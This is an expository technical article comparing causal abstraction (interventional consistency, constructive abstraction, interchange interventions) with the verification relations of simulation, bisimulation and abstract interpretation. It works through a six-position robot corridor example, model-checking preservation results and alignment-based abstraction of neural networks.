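# Causal abstraction compared with simulation, bisimulation and abstract interpretation

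## What kinds of system and abstraction are being compared?

An abstraction of a system is a simpler system that people study in its place. An engineer checking whether a program can crash reasons about a simplified version of the program rather than every bit in the computer's memory, and a doctor changing a patient's diet reasons about a simplified version of the body rather than every molecule in the blood. Both then apply their conclusions to the real system. This is safe only if the simple (abstract) system stands in the right relation to the detailed (concrete) one, and there is more than one view of what the right relation is.

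Program verification, the part of computer science that proves programs correct, has three well-established ways of relating a concrete system to an abstract one. In a *simulation*, the abstract system can match every step of the concrete one. In a *bisimulation*, each system can match every step of the other. *Abstract interpretation* links sets of states to abstract descriptions through a Galois connection, a matched pair of maps that gives every set its most precise safe description. A fourth way, *causal abstraction*, comes from the study of cause and effect. It requires interventional consistency, which means that changing the concrete system and then simplifying the result must give the same outcome as simplifying first and then making the corresponding change in the abstract system.

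How the four relations fit together matters in practice for world models, which are learned networks that predict the next internal state from the current one and an action, so that an agent can try out a plan before acting on it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) proposes the causal relation as the foundation of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find an intelligible algorithm inside a trained network. But the guarantee people usually want for a robot, such as that it never drives into a pit, is the kind that the verification relations were designed to preserve. We therefore need to know which facts about the abstract system must also hold of the concrete one under each relation, and whether interventional consistency implies any of the other three relations, so that anyone who has established it gets their guarantees as well.

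### Where the four relations come from

Simulation began with programmers' habits. Robin Milner noticed that programmers often store data in an awkward form for the sake of speed while still thinking about it in a natural one. One of Milner's examples is a program that replaces every occurrence of a character in a piece of text; the code shuffles arrays, but its author is thinking about strings. In a handwritten memo of 1970, which *where simulation came from* (2025) reproduces, Milner set out to make the link between the two explicit, and showed how the real program simulates "the ideal program that never got written". If the ideal program is correct, so is the real one. The published version followed a year later, when Milner (1971), in *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs*, treated two programs that simulate each other as versions of roughly the same algorithm. (Later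 usage turns the wording round. In Milner's memo the real program simulates the ideal one; today it is the abstract system that simulates the concrete one, because it can match the concrete steps.)

Bisimulation came ten years later. In *Concurrency and Automata on Infinite Sequences*, Park studied machines that read infinite sequences of symbols. He derived from Milner's simulation a general method for proving that two such machines accept the same sequences.

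Abstract interpretation grew out of program analysis. To find out whether a variable can ever be negative, for example, one can run the program on rough descriptions such as "positive" or "unknown" instead of actual numbers. Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, gave a single mathematical framework for many such analyses that had seemed unrelated. They showed that the results of a rough analysis are consistent with those of more refined analyses and with the program's formal meaning.

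Causal abstraction is much newer. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) examines when two causal models at different levels of detail can both describe the same system. Its example of a failure is total cholesterol, which researchers once treated as a cause of heart disease. Their experiments contradicted each other, with heart disease becoming more common in some when the total was raised and less common in others. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds with opposite effects on the heart, so two diets can raise it by the same amount but have opposite effects on heart disease. No simple model with total cholesterol as its variable can be right about both diets. The paper calls the relation that rules out such cases *exact transformation*. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2019) found this relation too permissive,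 since it can hold between models that differ in important ways, and proposed a series of stricter ones. The last is constructive abstraction, in which each abstract variable summarises its own separate group of concrete variables.

### Transition systems and their runs

The verification relations compare transition systems. A transition system consists of a set of states, a set of initial states, steps from one state to another, and labels that record which basic facts hold in each state. Steps may also carry the names of actions. For convenience, we require every state to have at least one step leading out of it, possibly back to itself. A run is then an endless sequence of states that starts in an initial state and follows a step each time.

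A robot in a corridor makes an example small enough to check by hand. The robot stands at one of six positions, numbered 0 to 5, and position 0 is a pit. It has two actions, left and right, which move it by one position, except that right at position 5 leaves it at 5 and neither action gets it out of the pit. The corridor wall changes colour at every step, from red to green to blue and back to red, whatever the robot does. The colour does not affect movement. A state is a position together with a colour, so there are 6 × 3 = 18 states, and with two actions in each there are 36 named steps. The robot starts at position 2 with a red wall. The label "pit" holds at position 0, and the label "goal" holds at positions 3, 4 and 5, where the robot can recharge.

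If the robot goes left twice, the run begins (2, red), (1, green), (0, blue). After that, the position stays at 0 forever and the wall keeps changing colour.

Facts about runs come in different kinds, and the differences will matter more than they seem to at first.

A *universal* property must hold on every run. One example is "no run reaches the pit". A universal property can also require something to happen, as in "every run eventually reaches the goal". The run above shows that both properties are false of this robot.

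An *existential* property needs only one run to make it true. "Some run reaches the goal" holds here, because a single move to the right takes the robot to position 3. If the robot chooses its actions, an existential property is true exactly when there is a plan that achieves it.

A *mixed* property combines "every" with "some". An example is "from every reachable state the goal can still be reached", which is false of the robot because it can reach the pit and cannot leave it. A single run cannot show whether this property holds, because the property depends on the options available at each point, including those the run does not take.

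If a guard blocks the robot's action left at position 1, no run reaches the pit, and the mixed property becomes true as well. If the guard also blocks right at position 2, the robot shuttles between positions 1 and 2 for ever. It is still true that no run reaches the pit, but the existential and mixed properties are now false. Blocking steps removes runs and never adds any, so it cannot make a true universal property false. It can make a true existential property false, and it can change a mixed property in either direction. An abstract system often has more runs than the concrete one, or fewer, so whether a proof carries over depends on the kind of property it proves.

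### Structural causal models

Causal abstraction instead compares structural causal models. A structural causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and one mechanism per variable. The mechanism is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. A solution gives every variable a value so that all the mechanisms hold at once. If no variable depends on itself through a loop, and the values of the inputs are given, there is exactly one solution.

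Rubenstein and colleagues illustrate this with a room that has two light bulbs and a window. Each bulb has a variable that records whether it is on, and a third variable records whether there is light in the room. The mechanism of the third is an "or", so there is light if either bulb is on or if daylight comes in. Whether the bulbs are on and whether it is day depend on noise, meaning factors outside the model.

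The model is causal because one can intervene on it. An intervention overrides how a variable gets its value, most simply by fixing that value. For example, taking out the first bulb replaces its mechanism with the constant "off" and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged, so the light in the room is still determined by the usual "or". Effects run only from the bulbs to the room, so forcing the room to be dark would leave the bulbs as they were.

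In the example, nobody can reach the light switch and the window has no curtains, so the only possible interventions are removing either bulb, removing both, or doing nothing. The list of allowed interventions is part of the model. Beckers and Halpern describe it as the set of interventions that one cares about, for instance because they are under one's control. Requiring a relation to hold "for every allowed intervention" can be a strong or a weak condition, depending on how long the list is.

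A soft intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with another function instead of a constant. Geiger and colleagues also allow operations that build the new mechanism from the old one, for example by negating its output.

### Unrolling a world model in time

A deterministic world model computes z′ = f(z, a), where z is the current internal state, a is the action and z′ is the next internal state. Given initial states and labels, this is a transition system with a step named a from each z to f(z, a). It is not yet a loop-free causal model, because the state depends on itself, with each z′ becoming the next z.

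Giving each time step its own copy of the variables removes the loop. The variables are then Z₀ for the first state, A₀ for the first action, Z₁, A₁ and so on up to some last step. The first state and the actions are inputs, and the mechanism of each later state Zₜ₊₁ is f(Zₜ, Aₜ), with the same f at every step. Each later state depends only on earlier variables, so each choice of inputs has exactly one solution.

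This is a standard construction. *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (2025) uses the same equation with a noise variable added for randomness in the transitions. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) adds mechanisms that compute each agent's action from the current state and some noise, so fixing an action means overriding the agent's policy. There can be infinitely many copies. Geiger and colleagues, for example, write the sorting algorithm bubble sort as a causal model with infinitely many rows of variables, one for each pass through the list. The construction relies on discrete time steps, and as *Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (2024) points out, it does not carry over directly to systems that change continuously.

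For the robot, the group of variables at time t consists of a position Pₜ, a colour Cₜ and an action Aₜ. The mechanism of Cₜ₊₁ looks only at Cₜ and moves the colour on by one. The mechanism of Pₜ₊₁ looks at Pₜ and Aₜ:

- if Pₜ is 0, then Pₜ₊₁ is 0;
- if Pₜ is above 0 and Aₜ is left, then Pₜ₊₁ is Pₜ − 1;
- if Pₜ is above 0 and Aₜ is right, then Pₜ₊₁ is Pₜ + 1, but never more than 5.

Over ten steps, that makes 11 positions, 11 colours and 10 actions, or 32 variables. In a real network, each group would hold all the coordinates of the internal state, perhaps hundreds. One could also add the activations of the layers that compute f as variables between one state and the next.

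Part of the translation between the causal model and the transition system is exact. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose ten actions. Each choice is an intervention on the action variables, and the causal model's solution under that intervention is the beginning of a run of the transition system. Branching in the transition system therefore corresponds to a choice of intervention in the causal model.

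But the causal model also permits operations that no run contains. If the robot goes left twice, its positions are 2, 1, 0. Intervening to set P₂ to 5 changes them to 2, 1, 5, and the robot continues from the far end of the corridor, although no step of the transition system leads from position 1 to position 5. Intervening on the wall colour also makes a change that no step can make. Anyone who compares causal abstraction with the verification relations must therefore first decide whether to allow interventions only on actions or on states as well.

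### Two candidate abstractions of the robot

An abstraction map, written τ, sends each concrete state to an abstract state. Two such maps will serve as test cases.

The first abstraction, "forget the colour", keeps the position and drops the wall colour, so the 18 states become 6, each standing for three concrete ones. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) uses a similar example in reinforcement learning. It describes a relation under which two views of a room are equivalent when the dishes are in the same places and equally dirty, whatever the wallpaper looks like.

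The second map is coarser. It also drops the colour, and it groups the positions into pit {0}, near {1, 2} and far {3, 4, 5}. The three abstract states stand for 3, 6 and 9 concrete states respectively. Neither map groups a state labelled "pit" or "goal" with one that lacks that label, so both labels are still well defined on the abstract states.

In the unrolled causal model, τ works on one moment at a time, combining Pₜ and Cₜ into a single abstract variable and leaving the action unchanged. Either way, the map supplies only the abstract states or values. Someone still has to choose the abstract steps or mechanisms, and the four relations place different conditions on that choice.

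## Which properties do simulation and bisimulation preserve?

Simulation requires that whatever the concrete system does, the abstract system can do something that looks the same. Bisimulation also requires the concrete system to be able to match whatever the abstract system does. Simulation is much easier to satisfy, but fewer kinds of properties proved of the abstract system carry over to the concrete one.

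### The two definitions

Let R be a relation that pairs concrete states with abstract ones. If R comes from an abstraction map τ, each concrete state s has exactly one partner, τ(s), but in general a state may have several. R is a simulation if it meets three conditions, which Grumberg (2002), in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, sets out as follows:

- every concrete initial state has a partner that is an abstract initial state;
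- partners carry the same labels;
- if s and t are partners and the concrete system has a step from s to s′, the abstract system has a step from t to some partner t′ of s′.

When steps carry the names of actions, the matching step must have the same name.

R is a bisimulation if the first and third conditions also hold in the other direction, so every abstract initial state is related to a concrete initial state, and every abstract step from t has a matching concrete step from s.

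Under an abstraction map, each abstract state stands for a group of concrete states. In a simulation, an abstract step from one group to another must exist if *some* state in the first group has a step into the second. A bisimulation also requires that the abstract step exist only if *all* states in the first group have such a step.

Once we have a map, the smallest set of abstract steps that gives a simulation contains only those that some concrete step forces. Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, call the result the minimal abstraction. Adding more steps preserves the simulation but reduces precision. Engineers often accept this loss because computing the exact set may take more memory than they have, while a slightly larger set can be computed directly from the program text.

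### What simulation carries over

Suppose R is a simulation, and take any concrete run s₀, s₁, s₂, … The first condition gives an abstract initial state t₀ that is a partner of s₀. The third gives a step from t₀ to a partner t₁ of s₁, then a step from t₁ to a partner t₂ of s₂, and so on forever. The second condition ensures that partners carry the same labels, so every concrete run has an abstract counterpart with the same labels at every moment.

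So if no abstract run reaches the pit, no concrete run does either. The same argument applies to "every run eventually reaches the goal" and to any other universal property of the labels along a run.

It even covers properties that nest one "every run" inside another. These properties can be written in ACTL*, which is part of a logic called CTL*. CTL* builds properties from basic facts using "and", "or" and "not", temporal words such as "next" and "until", and two quantifiers, "on every run from here" and "on some run from here". ACTL* has only the first quantifier, and it allows "not" only in front of basic facts because negating "every run" would be a way to express "some run". Linear-time properties are simpler because they have a single "every run" at the front.

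Clarke and colleagues prove, by induction on how the property is built up, that if an ACTL* property holds in the abstract system, it holds in the concrete one. The proof needs the simulation only for properties of the form "on every run from here, φ". When the simulation pairs a concrete state s with an abstract state t, every run from s has a matching run from t. If the property holds at t, the matching run satisfies φ, and by the induction hypothesis the concrete run does too.

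They used this theorem to check a 16-bit hardware multiplier too complicated for their tools to check directly. The circuit multiplies by repeated doubling and adding. They replaced one factor and the running total by their remainders on division by 5. This is harmless because one can double and add remainders without knowing the original numbers. Then they did the same with 7, 9, 11 and 32. Together the five remainders determine any number below 5 × 7 × 9 × 11 × 32 = 110,880, which covers all 65,536 possible outputs. The whole check took just under half an hour on a workstation of the time.

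They had proved that on every run the circuit eventually gives either the right product or an overflow signal. As they point out, a multiplier that always signalled an overflow would pass this test. They ruled that out with a second abstraction, which keeps only the rough size of each number.

Existential properties carry over in the opposite direction, from concrete to abstract. If some concrete run reaches the goal, a corresponding abstract run does too. But an abstract run that reaches the goal does not show that a concrete run can, because it may use a step that only some members of a group have. Clarke and colleagues note that this makes it harder to show that a program cannot get stuck, since the extra abstract steps may hide a dead end. One has to prove the stronger property that the program always makes progress. In a footnote, one of the three, preferring "systems that will do something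 useful to those that might", says that people should want this stronger property anyway.

Mixed properties do not carry over in either direction. Imagine two delivery robots. The first drives forward to a junction, where it can turn left to a charger or right to a store room. The second also starts by driving forward, but it has two possible "forward" steps and cannot control which one happens. One ends at a bend that leads only left, to the charger, and the other at a bend that leads only right, to the store room. Each robot stays at the charger or store room once it arrives.

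The first system simulates the second, since we can pair both bends with the junction. In the first system, the robot can still reach the charger after every first step, but in the second its first step may take it to the wrong bend. A mixed property can therefore be true of the abstract system and false of the concrete one. The opposite can also happen, because an abstract system may contain a dead end that the concrete one lacks.

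### What bisimulation carries over

There is no bisimulation between the two delivery robots, because it would have to pair the bend that leads to the charger with the junction, and the junction has a right turn that the bend cannot match.

A bisimulation also preserves mixed properties, such as "from every reachable state the goal can still be reached". Suppose this property holds in the abstract system, and let s be any reachable concrete state. Matching the steps that led to s gives a reachable abstract state t that is a partner of s. By assumption, some abstract run leads from t to the goal. The extra condition lets us match that run step by step in the concrete system, starting at s. Since partners have the same labels, the concrete run also ends at the goal.

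Switching back and forth like this handles any combination of "every" and "some". Browne, Clarke and Grumberg (1988) prove that partners satisfy exactly the same CTL* properties, so both successes and failures in the abstract system carry over to the concrete one. Grumberg notes that the same is true of the modal mu-calculus, a logic that starts from statements about a single step and adds definitions that refer to themselves. For example, the states that can reach the goal form the smallest set that contains the goal states and every state with a step into the set.

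Browne and colleagues show that, for finite systems, no relation weaker than bisimulation preserves all CTL* properties. They build up the relation in stages. At stage 0, two states are equivalent if they carry the same labels. At each later stage, they must also match each other's steps, and the steps must end in states that were equivalent at the stage before. In a finite system the stages eventually stop changing, and the result is the coarsest bisimulation, the one that merges as many states as possible. If two states stop being equivalent at some stage, a formula can describe a difference between them that appears within that many steps. So any relation that pairs states that are not bisimilar fails to preserve at least one CTL* property.

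### When equal traces are enough

A trace is the sequence of action names and labels that an outside observer could record during a run. Two systems can have the same traces without being bisimilar, so comparing the traces that tests produce is not enough, in general, to establish bisimilarity.

The two delivery robots have the same traces: forward and left to the charger, or forward and right to the store room. They are not bisimilar, because they choose between the two destinations at different times. *The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum I*, van Glabbeek's classification of process equivalences, expresses this difference as an algebraic law. Doing a and then choosing between x and y has the same traces as choosing between "a then x" and "a then y", but the two are not bisimilar.

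The second robot can differ only because it has two steps with the same action from the same state. A system is deterministic if it has one initial state and at most one step per action from each state. Park observed that deterministic systems with equal traces are bisimilar, and van Glabbeek shows that all the relations between trace equivalence and bisimilarity also coincide for these systems.

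The proof is short if both systems also accept every action in every state. Pair s with t if some sequence of actions leads to s in one system and to t in the other. The traces are equal, so s and t carry the same labels. If either system now takes action a, the other has exactly one step named a, and the two new states are partners again because the same longer sequence leads to both. (The labels are essential here. Any two systems that accept every action allow the same sequences of action names, so the names alone would tell us nothing.)

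In this setting, if the concrete system accepts every action and the abstract system is deterministic, any simulation of the concrete system by the abstract one is also a bisimulation. If the simulation relates a concrete state s to an abstract state t, and t has a step named a, then s has a step named a too, because the concrete system accepts every action. The simulation matches that step with a step named a from t, and t has only one because the abstract system is deterministic. So s can match every step from t, as bisimulation requires.

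A world model z′ = f(z, a) is deterministic and accepts every action. We can group its states with a map and keep only the abstract steps that correspond to at least one concrete step. This grouping is a bisimulation exactly when the abstract system is deterministic. If an action leads from one group to two others, each concrete state in the first group goes to only one of them, so it can't match the abstract step to the other.

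### The robot in the corridor

The robot's next position depends on its present position and the action, not on the colour of the wall. If we forget the colour, each action still leads from each position to exactly one position, so the abstract system is deterministic and the abstraction is a bisimulation. It reduces 18 states to 6 and 36 steps to 12, and every CTL* property about "pit" and "goal" has the same truth value in both systems.

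This depends on the labels. If we added "red" as a label to reason about when the wall is red, forgetting the colour would violate the second condition. No other grouping would work either. Red, blue and green walls differ in how many steps they need to become red, and the positions differ in how far they are from the pit, so all 18 states would have to stay separate.

The three bands behave differently. Keeping only the necessary steps gives the following abstract system, which starts in "near".

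| Band | After left | After right |
|---|---|---|
| pit (0) | pit | pit |
| near (1, 2) | pit or near | near or far |
| far (3, 4, 5) | near or far | far |

This is a simulation but not a bisimulation. Moving left from "near" can lead to the pit because it does so from position 1, but a robot at position 2 has no matching step.

In the abstract system, one left step from "far" leads to "near" or "far". This proves that the concrete robot can safely take one left step from any of the three positions in the band, even though the abstract system is inexact.

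Two left steps are safe as well, since even from position 3 the robot only gets to position 1. But the abstract system has a run from "far" to "near" to "pit". This run is a false counterexample because it violates the property but corresponds to no concrete run. When the abstract system fails a check, we do not yet know whether the robot can violate the property or the abstraction introduced the violation.

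The bands also fail to preserve a property that requires something to happen. A real robot that always goes left must end up in the pit within five steps. In the abstract system, going left from "near" may lead back to "near", and this can repeat for ever. The real robot can make that move only once, from position 2 to position 1.

A false counterexample can show which abstract state is too coarse. A left step from "far" into "near" always ends at position 2, but only position 1 has a left step into the pit. Splitting "near" into its two positions removes the false counterexample and lets us prove that a robot that starts at position 2 and always goes left falls into the pit. The new abstract system has four states and is still not a bisimulation, but it is precise enough for both questions. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* automates this kind of repair within the framework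 of Clarke and colleagues, and reports experiments on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 one-bit memory cells.

### The price of exactness

If we keep only the label "pit", we can find the coarsest bisimulation with the stages of Browne and colleagues. Stage 0 has two groups, position 0 and all the rest. Position 1 splits off first because it is the only one in the second group with a step into the pit. Position 2 splits off next because it has a step to position 1, then position 3 splits off, and finally 4 and 5 separate. The coarsest bisimulation therefore keeps all six positions separate. For example, "some run reaches the pit in exactly three steps" is true at position 3 and false at position 4, so no exact abstraction can merge the two.

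A bisimulation would need a thousand abstract states for a corridor with a thousand positions, while three bands would still give a simulation. Program verifiers have long worked with this trade-off. Ranzato and Tapparo's *Generalized Strong Preservation by Abstract Interpretation* treats the algorithms for finding coarsest bisimulations as a special case of making an abstract domain complete, which means removing its avoidable losses of precision.

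Clarke and colleagues write that in their experience exact abstractions allow very little simplification, whereas their one-way abstractions handled a circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states. This is weaker evidence against bisimulation than it seems, because their definition of "exact" is stricter than bisimulation. For every abstract step, they require every state in the first group to have a step to *every* state in the second. Forgetting the robot's wall colour fails this test, because a red wall never turns directly blue, but it is still a bisimulation.

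How far bisimulation can shrink a system depends on the system. *Logical Characterization of Coherent Uninterpreted Programs* (Hari Govind V K, Shoham and Gurfinkel, 2021) studies programs whose basic operations have no fixed meaning, except that the same inputs always give the same output. It proves that an important class of these programs is bisimilar to finite systems, even though the programs may have infinitely many states. Bisimulation can remove any amount of detail without loss if that detail never affects the labels. The robot's position always affects them eventually, so it can't be removed this way.

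Two systems that simulate each other satisfy the same universal properties, meaning those expressible in ACTL*, even if they are not bisimilar. Dams, Grumberg and Gerth, in *Generation of Reduced Models for Checking Fragments of CTL*, use this to get smaller systems than bisimulation allows. This does not help with the corridor, because mutual simulation and bisimulation coincide in a deterministic system that accepts every action.

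### Carrying over a controller

So far we have asked what holds on all runs or on some run. Control raises a different question, because a controller chooses the actions but not always their outcomes. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, distinguishes an adversary's choices from a controller's. A nondeterministic abstraction contains both kinds. In the bands example, the controller can pick "right" in "near", but whether the system stays in "near" or moves to "far" depends on the exact position, which the abstraction leaves out.

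An optimistic planner would assume it can choose the outcome as well as the action, and conclude that one move right from "near" reaches the goal. That works from position 2 but fails from position 1. A cautious planner picks an action only if all its abstract outcomes are acceptable. To stay out of the pit, it can always go right in "near", since the outcomes are "near" and "far", and this plan works for the real robot. But it would find no plan guaranteed to reach the goal, because the abstract system might stay in "near" forever, even though the real robot needs at most two moves.

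Even a cautious plan can fail if some actions are not always available. Suppose a motor fault prevents the robot from going right at position 1, so it can only go left there. The only remaining right step from "near" starts at position 2 and ends in "far". After its necessary steps are recomputed, the abstract system seems to guarantee that going right from "near" reaches the goal. It still simulates the robot, because it can match every step the robot can take. But a robot at position 1 cannot go right as planned, and going left takes it into the pit.

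Ordinary simulation allows this because it only constrains the steps that the concrete system has, and doesn't require it to have the steps that a plan needs. *Alternating simulation* adds that requirement. Initial states and labels must match as before. If a concrete state s and an abstract state t are partners, then for every action a that the controller may choose at t, there must be an action b available at s such that every outcome of b from s has a partner among the outcomes of a from t. The name refers to the change of direction between matching abstract actions with concrete ones and matching concrete outcomes with abstract ones.

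With this condition, a controller can keep track of an abstract partner while the concrete system runs. At each step, it looks up the abstract plan's action a, performs the corresponding b, and finds a partner for whatever state results. Every run it produces then matches one the abstract plan allows, so if the plan guarantees a universal property, the concrete system has it too.

The faulty robot fails the condition at position 1, where the only available action leads to the pit but the plan allows only "far". An ordinary simulation with matching action names is enough for the working robot, or for any world model that accepts every action in every state, because the controller can choose b = a.

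## What does interventional consistency require?

Interventional consistency requires that intervening on a system and then simplifying gives the same abstract result as simplifying first and then making the corresponding intervention. Simulation and bisimulation instead compare the steps that two systems can take.

### The definition

Geiger and colleagues state the condition with two maps. The map τ translates outcomes of the concrete model M into outcomes of the abstract model N, and the map ω translates interventions. N is an *exact transformation* of M under τ and ω if every intervention I in the domain of ω satisfies

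τ(Solve(M under I)) = Solve(N under ω(I)).

"Solve" is the set of solutions a model has after the intervention. For the unrolled robot, the only solution is a whole run together with its actions. A model with loops can have several solutions or none, and the equation then compares the two models' sets of solutions.

Both maps may be partial, leaving some concrete outcomes and interventions without a translation. For example, one of the networks in the paper represents a triangle by the pair (0.682, 0.333) and two other shapes by two other pairs. No other pair has a translation in the abstract model. The equation fails if an intervention in the domain of ω leads to an outcome outside the domain of τ.

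Both maps must also be surjective, meaning that every abstract setting is the translation of some concrete setting and every abstract intervention under consideration comes from some concrete intervention.

Finally, ω must preserve the order of interventions. One intervention is below another if carrying it out after the other changes nothing. "Go left first" is below "go left twice", because once both actions are fixed, fixing the first one again changes nothing. The translations of these two interventions must be in the same order.

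Interventional consistency requires an equality, which makes it stricter than simulation in one respect. Simulation allows the abstract model to have behaviour that the concrete system lacks. Under interventional consistency, an abstract model that allows the robot to end up in either "pit" or "near" fails if the robot can only end up in one of them.

### Checking the robot by hand

The abstraction in this example drops the wall colour, and Qₜ is the abstract position at time t. The robot starts at position 2 with a red wall. We fix its first three actions to left and set its state at time 2 to position 5 with a green wall.

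In the concrete model, the robot moves from 2 to 1, our intervention moves it to 5, and then it goes left to 4. The wall is red, then green, then green again because we set it, then blue. If we ignore the colours, we are left with the positions 2, 1, 5, 4.

For the other route, we translate the intervention first. It becomes "go left three times and set Q₂ to 5". The abstract model starts at 2, moves to 1, jumps to 5 and goes left to 4, so the results agree. As a diagram (leaving out the actions on the right, which τ does not change):

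```
left, left, left;          solve
5 at time 2             ---------->   2, 1, 5, 4

      ^                                   ^
      | ω                                 | τ

left, left, left;          solve
(5, green) at time 2    ---------->   (2, red), (1, green), (5, green), (4, blue)
```

The same holds for every other choice of actions and states, because the robot's next position never depends on the colour.

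Bisimulation between deterministic systems has a diagram of the same kind. Let f be the concrete step function and g the abstract one. The diagram then says that τ(f(z, a)) = g(τ(z), a) for every state z and action a:

```
(τ(z), a)     g
           ------>   g(τ(z), a) = τ(f(z, a))

    ^                     ^
    | τ                   | τ

 (z, a)       f
           ------>   f(z, a)
```

For instance, a left step from (5, green) leads to (4, blue), which translates to 4. Translating first gives 5, and a left step from there also leads to 4. If τ reaches every abstract state, only one g is suitable, because each abstract state is the translation of some concrete state, which determines where g must send it.

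The two diagrams differ in their horizontal arrows, which are steps of the system in bisimulation and interventions followed through to their outcome in causal abstraction. The bisimulation equation must hold for every state and action. The causal equation must hold only for interventions in the domain of ω, but it compares complete outcomes, so a single intervention can test many steps at once.

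### Who decides which interventions count?

Whoever compares the two models chooses the domain of ω, and this choice can decide the result.

Suppose an abstract model has three bands, "pit", "near" and "far", and that moving left from "near" leads to "near" while moving right leads to "far". Both results are correct for a robot taking a single step from position 2, so the model is interventionally consistent for that step if the domain contains only the choice of action.

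Another intervention places the robot at position 1 before it moves. Moving left then takes it into the pit, but the abstract model still predicts "near". Changing the abstract rule to fix this would make the model wrong about position 2. No abstract rule is therefore correct for every intervention on the longer list, even though the robot and the bands have not changed.

Lorenz and Tull (2026) write in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that any notion of causal abstraction is only "as strong as" the set of interventions it covers. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives an example in which an abstract model has lost a causal link but still counts as an exact transformation, because the definition tests it on too few interventions.

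### From exact transformation to constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern tighten the definition in four stages, and an example of something the previous definition wrongly allows motivates most of them.

The exact transformation of Rubenstein and colleagues compares probability distributions, so a convenient choice of distribution can hide differences between the models. "Abstracting Causal Models" defines a *uniform transformation*, which has to work for every distribution over the concrete model's inputs. The paper proves that this is equivalent to having a map from concrete to abstract inputs such that, for each input, intervening on the concrete model and then abstracting the result gives the same state as applying the corresponding intervention to the abstract model with the mapped input.

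Uniform transformations still place too few constraints on ω. Suppose that lamp 2 copies lamp 1 in one model, while the two lamps are independent in a second model. The first model allows only interventions on lamp 1, and the second allows only interventions that set both lamps to the same value. If ω translates "switch on lamp 1" as "switch on both lamps", the models agree perfectly in both directions, even though only the first contains a causal link between the lamps.

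The remedy is to derive ω from τ. To translate a concrete intervention, we apply τ to every concrete setting compatible with it. If the resulting set is exactly the set of abstract settings compatible with some abstract intervention, ω maps the concrete intervention to that abstract one. Otherwise, ω is undefined for that concrete intervention. In this example, τ leaves the lamps as they are, so ω must translate "switch on lamp 1" as "switch on lamp 1".

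Some interventions on a concrete model have no translation in the abstract model. Suppose the concrete model has 99 voters, and the abstract model records only the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33. If we fix one person's vote to yes, the total for that person's group can be anything from 1 to 33. No abstract intervention has this effect, because an abstract intervention either fixes the total or leaves it free. Fixing all 33 votes in a group does have a translation, because it fixes the total.

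An *abstraction*, in Beckers and Halpern's sense, is a uniform transformation that uses this derived ω and has a surjective τ. Surjectivity rules out abstract models with more detail than the concrete one. Without it, one could give the abstract model a switch that is always on, and let the model behave in any way when the switch is off.

This still requires choosing which interventions to allow. A *strong abstraction* removes that choice by allowing every intervention on the abstract variables and every concrete intervention that has a translation.

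Some useful abstractions fail this test. Suppose the concrete model records an object's mass, speed and height, and the abstract model records its kinetic and potential energy. If we fix only the mass, any pair of energies is still possible with a suitable speed and height, so the derived translation is "do nothing". But doubling the mass at the same speed and height doubles both energies, so that translation is wrong. The energy model is still a good abstraction if we only allow interventions that set mass, speed and height together.

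In another example, the abstract variables count the black pixels in the upper half and the left half of a picture. The halves overlap, so setting one count restricts the other. It makes sense to intervene on both counts together, but strong abstraction requires that we can also intervene on each one separately.

The last stage is *constructive abstraction*, which is strong abstraction where each abstract variable summarises its own separate group of concrete variables. The abstract model ignores any concrete variables outside these groups. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most common kind in practice.

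They also conjecture that, under some minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. Wentworth doubts this in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*. His proposed counterexample is a system that shuffles a list of variables, with the order of the shuffle itself a variable. An abstract model that puts the list back in order needs the shuffle variable to compute every item, so the groups of low-level variables overlap. He acknowledges that some other map might still produce separate groups. Englberger and Dhami (2025) say in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* that they can describe strong abstractions that are not constructive, but Lorenz and Tull still treat the conjecture as open in a later paper.

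### Aligning groups of variables

Geiger and colleagues define constructive abstraction using an *alignment*, which assigns a non-overlapping group of concrete variables to each abstract variable and ignores the rest. For each abstract variable, the alignment also includes a map from the values of its group to a value of that variable. Together these maps determine τ and ω. The abstract model is a constructive abstraction if it is an exact transformation of the concrete model under τ and ω.

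In this version, ω only translates interventions that fix whole groups of variables, so the check above set the colour along with the robot's position. ω is undefined for an intervention that sets only the colour. Beckers and Halpern's rule would translate that intervention to "do nothing", since every abstract run is still possible whatever the colour. Their rule therefore also tests whether changing the colour affects the robot's position, which it does not.

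The maps within an alignment can be partial, so after choosing the groups, the analyst can still narrow the domain by leaving some of a group's values untranslated. This removes every intervention that uses those values.

Any alignment can be broken down into three operations:

- *marginalisation* drops the variables that the abstract model ignores, and connects their causes directly to their effects;
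- *variable merge* turns each group into a single variable, whose value is still the full list of the group's values;
- *value merge* treats some of those values as the same.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its three hidden units compute x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁ and x₁ + x₂, with any negative result replaced by 0. The output is half the sum of the three units. For the inputs 3 and 1, the units are 2, 0 and 4, and the output is 3.

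Marginalisation drops the third unit and lets the output depend directly on the two inputs. Variable merge combines the other two units into a pair. Value merge then replaces the pair with a yes or no that records whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂. The final model outputs x₁ if the answer is yes and x₂ if it is no. It matches the network's output on every input.

Englberger and Dhami, who restate causal abstraction using category theory, require a separate equality for each abstract mechanism. Lorenz and Tull show that this requirement is stricter than constructive abstraction, which only requires the outcomes of interventions to agree.

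### Interchange interventions

Nobody can try every possible intervention on a large network, and most settings of its hidden units never occur when it runs. Researchers therefore usually take intervention values from the network itself. In an *interchange intervention*, they run the network on one input, the base, but replace some of its activations with those produced by another input, the source. They make the corresponding replacement in the abstract model and compare the results. An interchange intervention can use several sources, each for a different set of variables.

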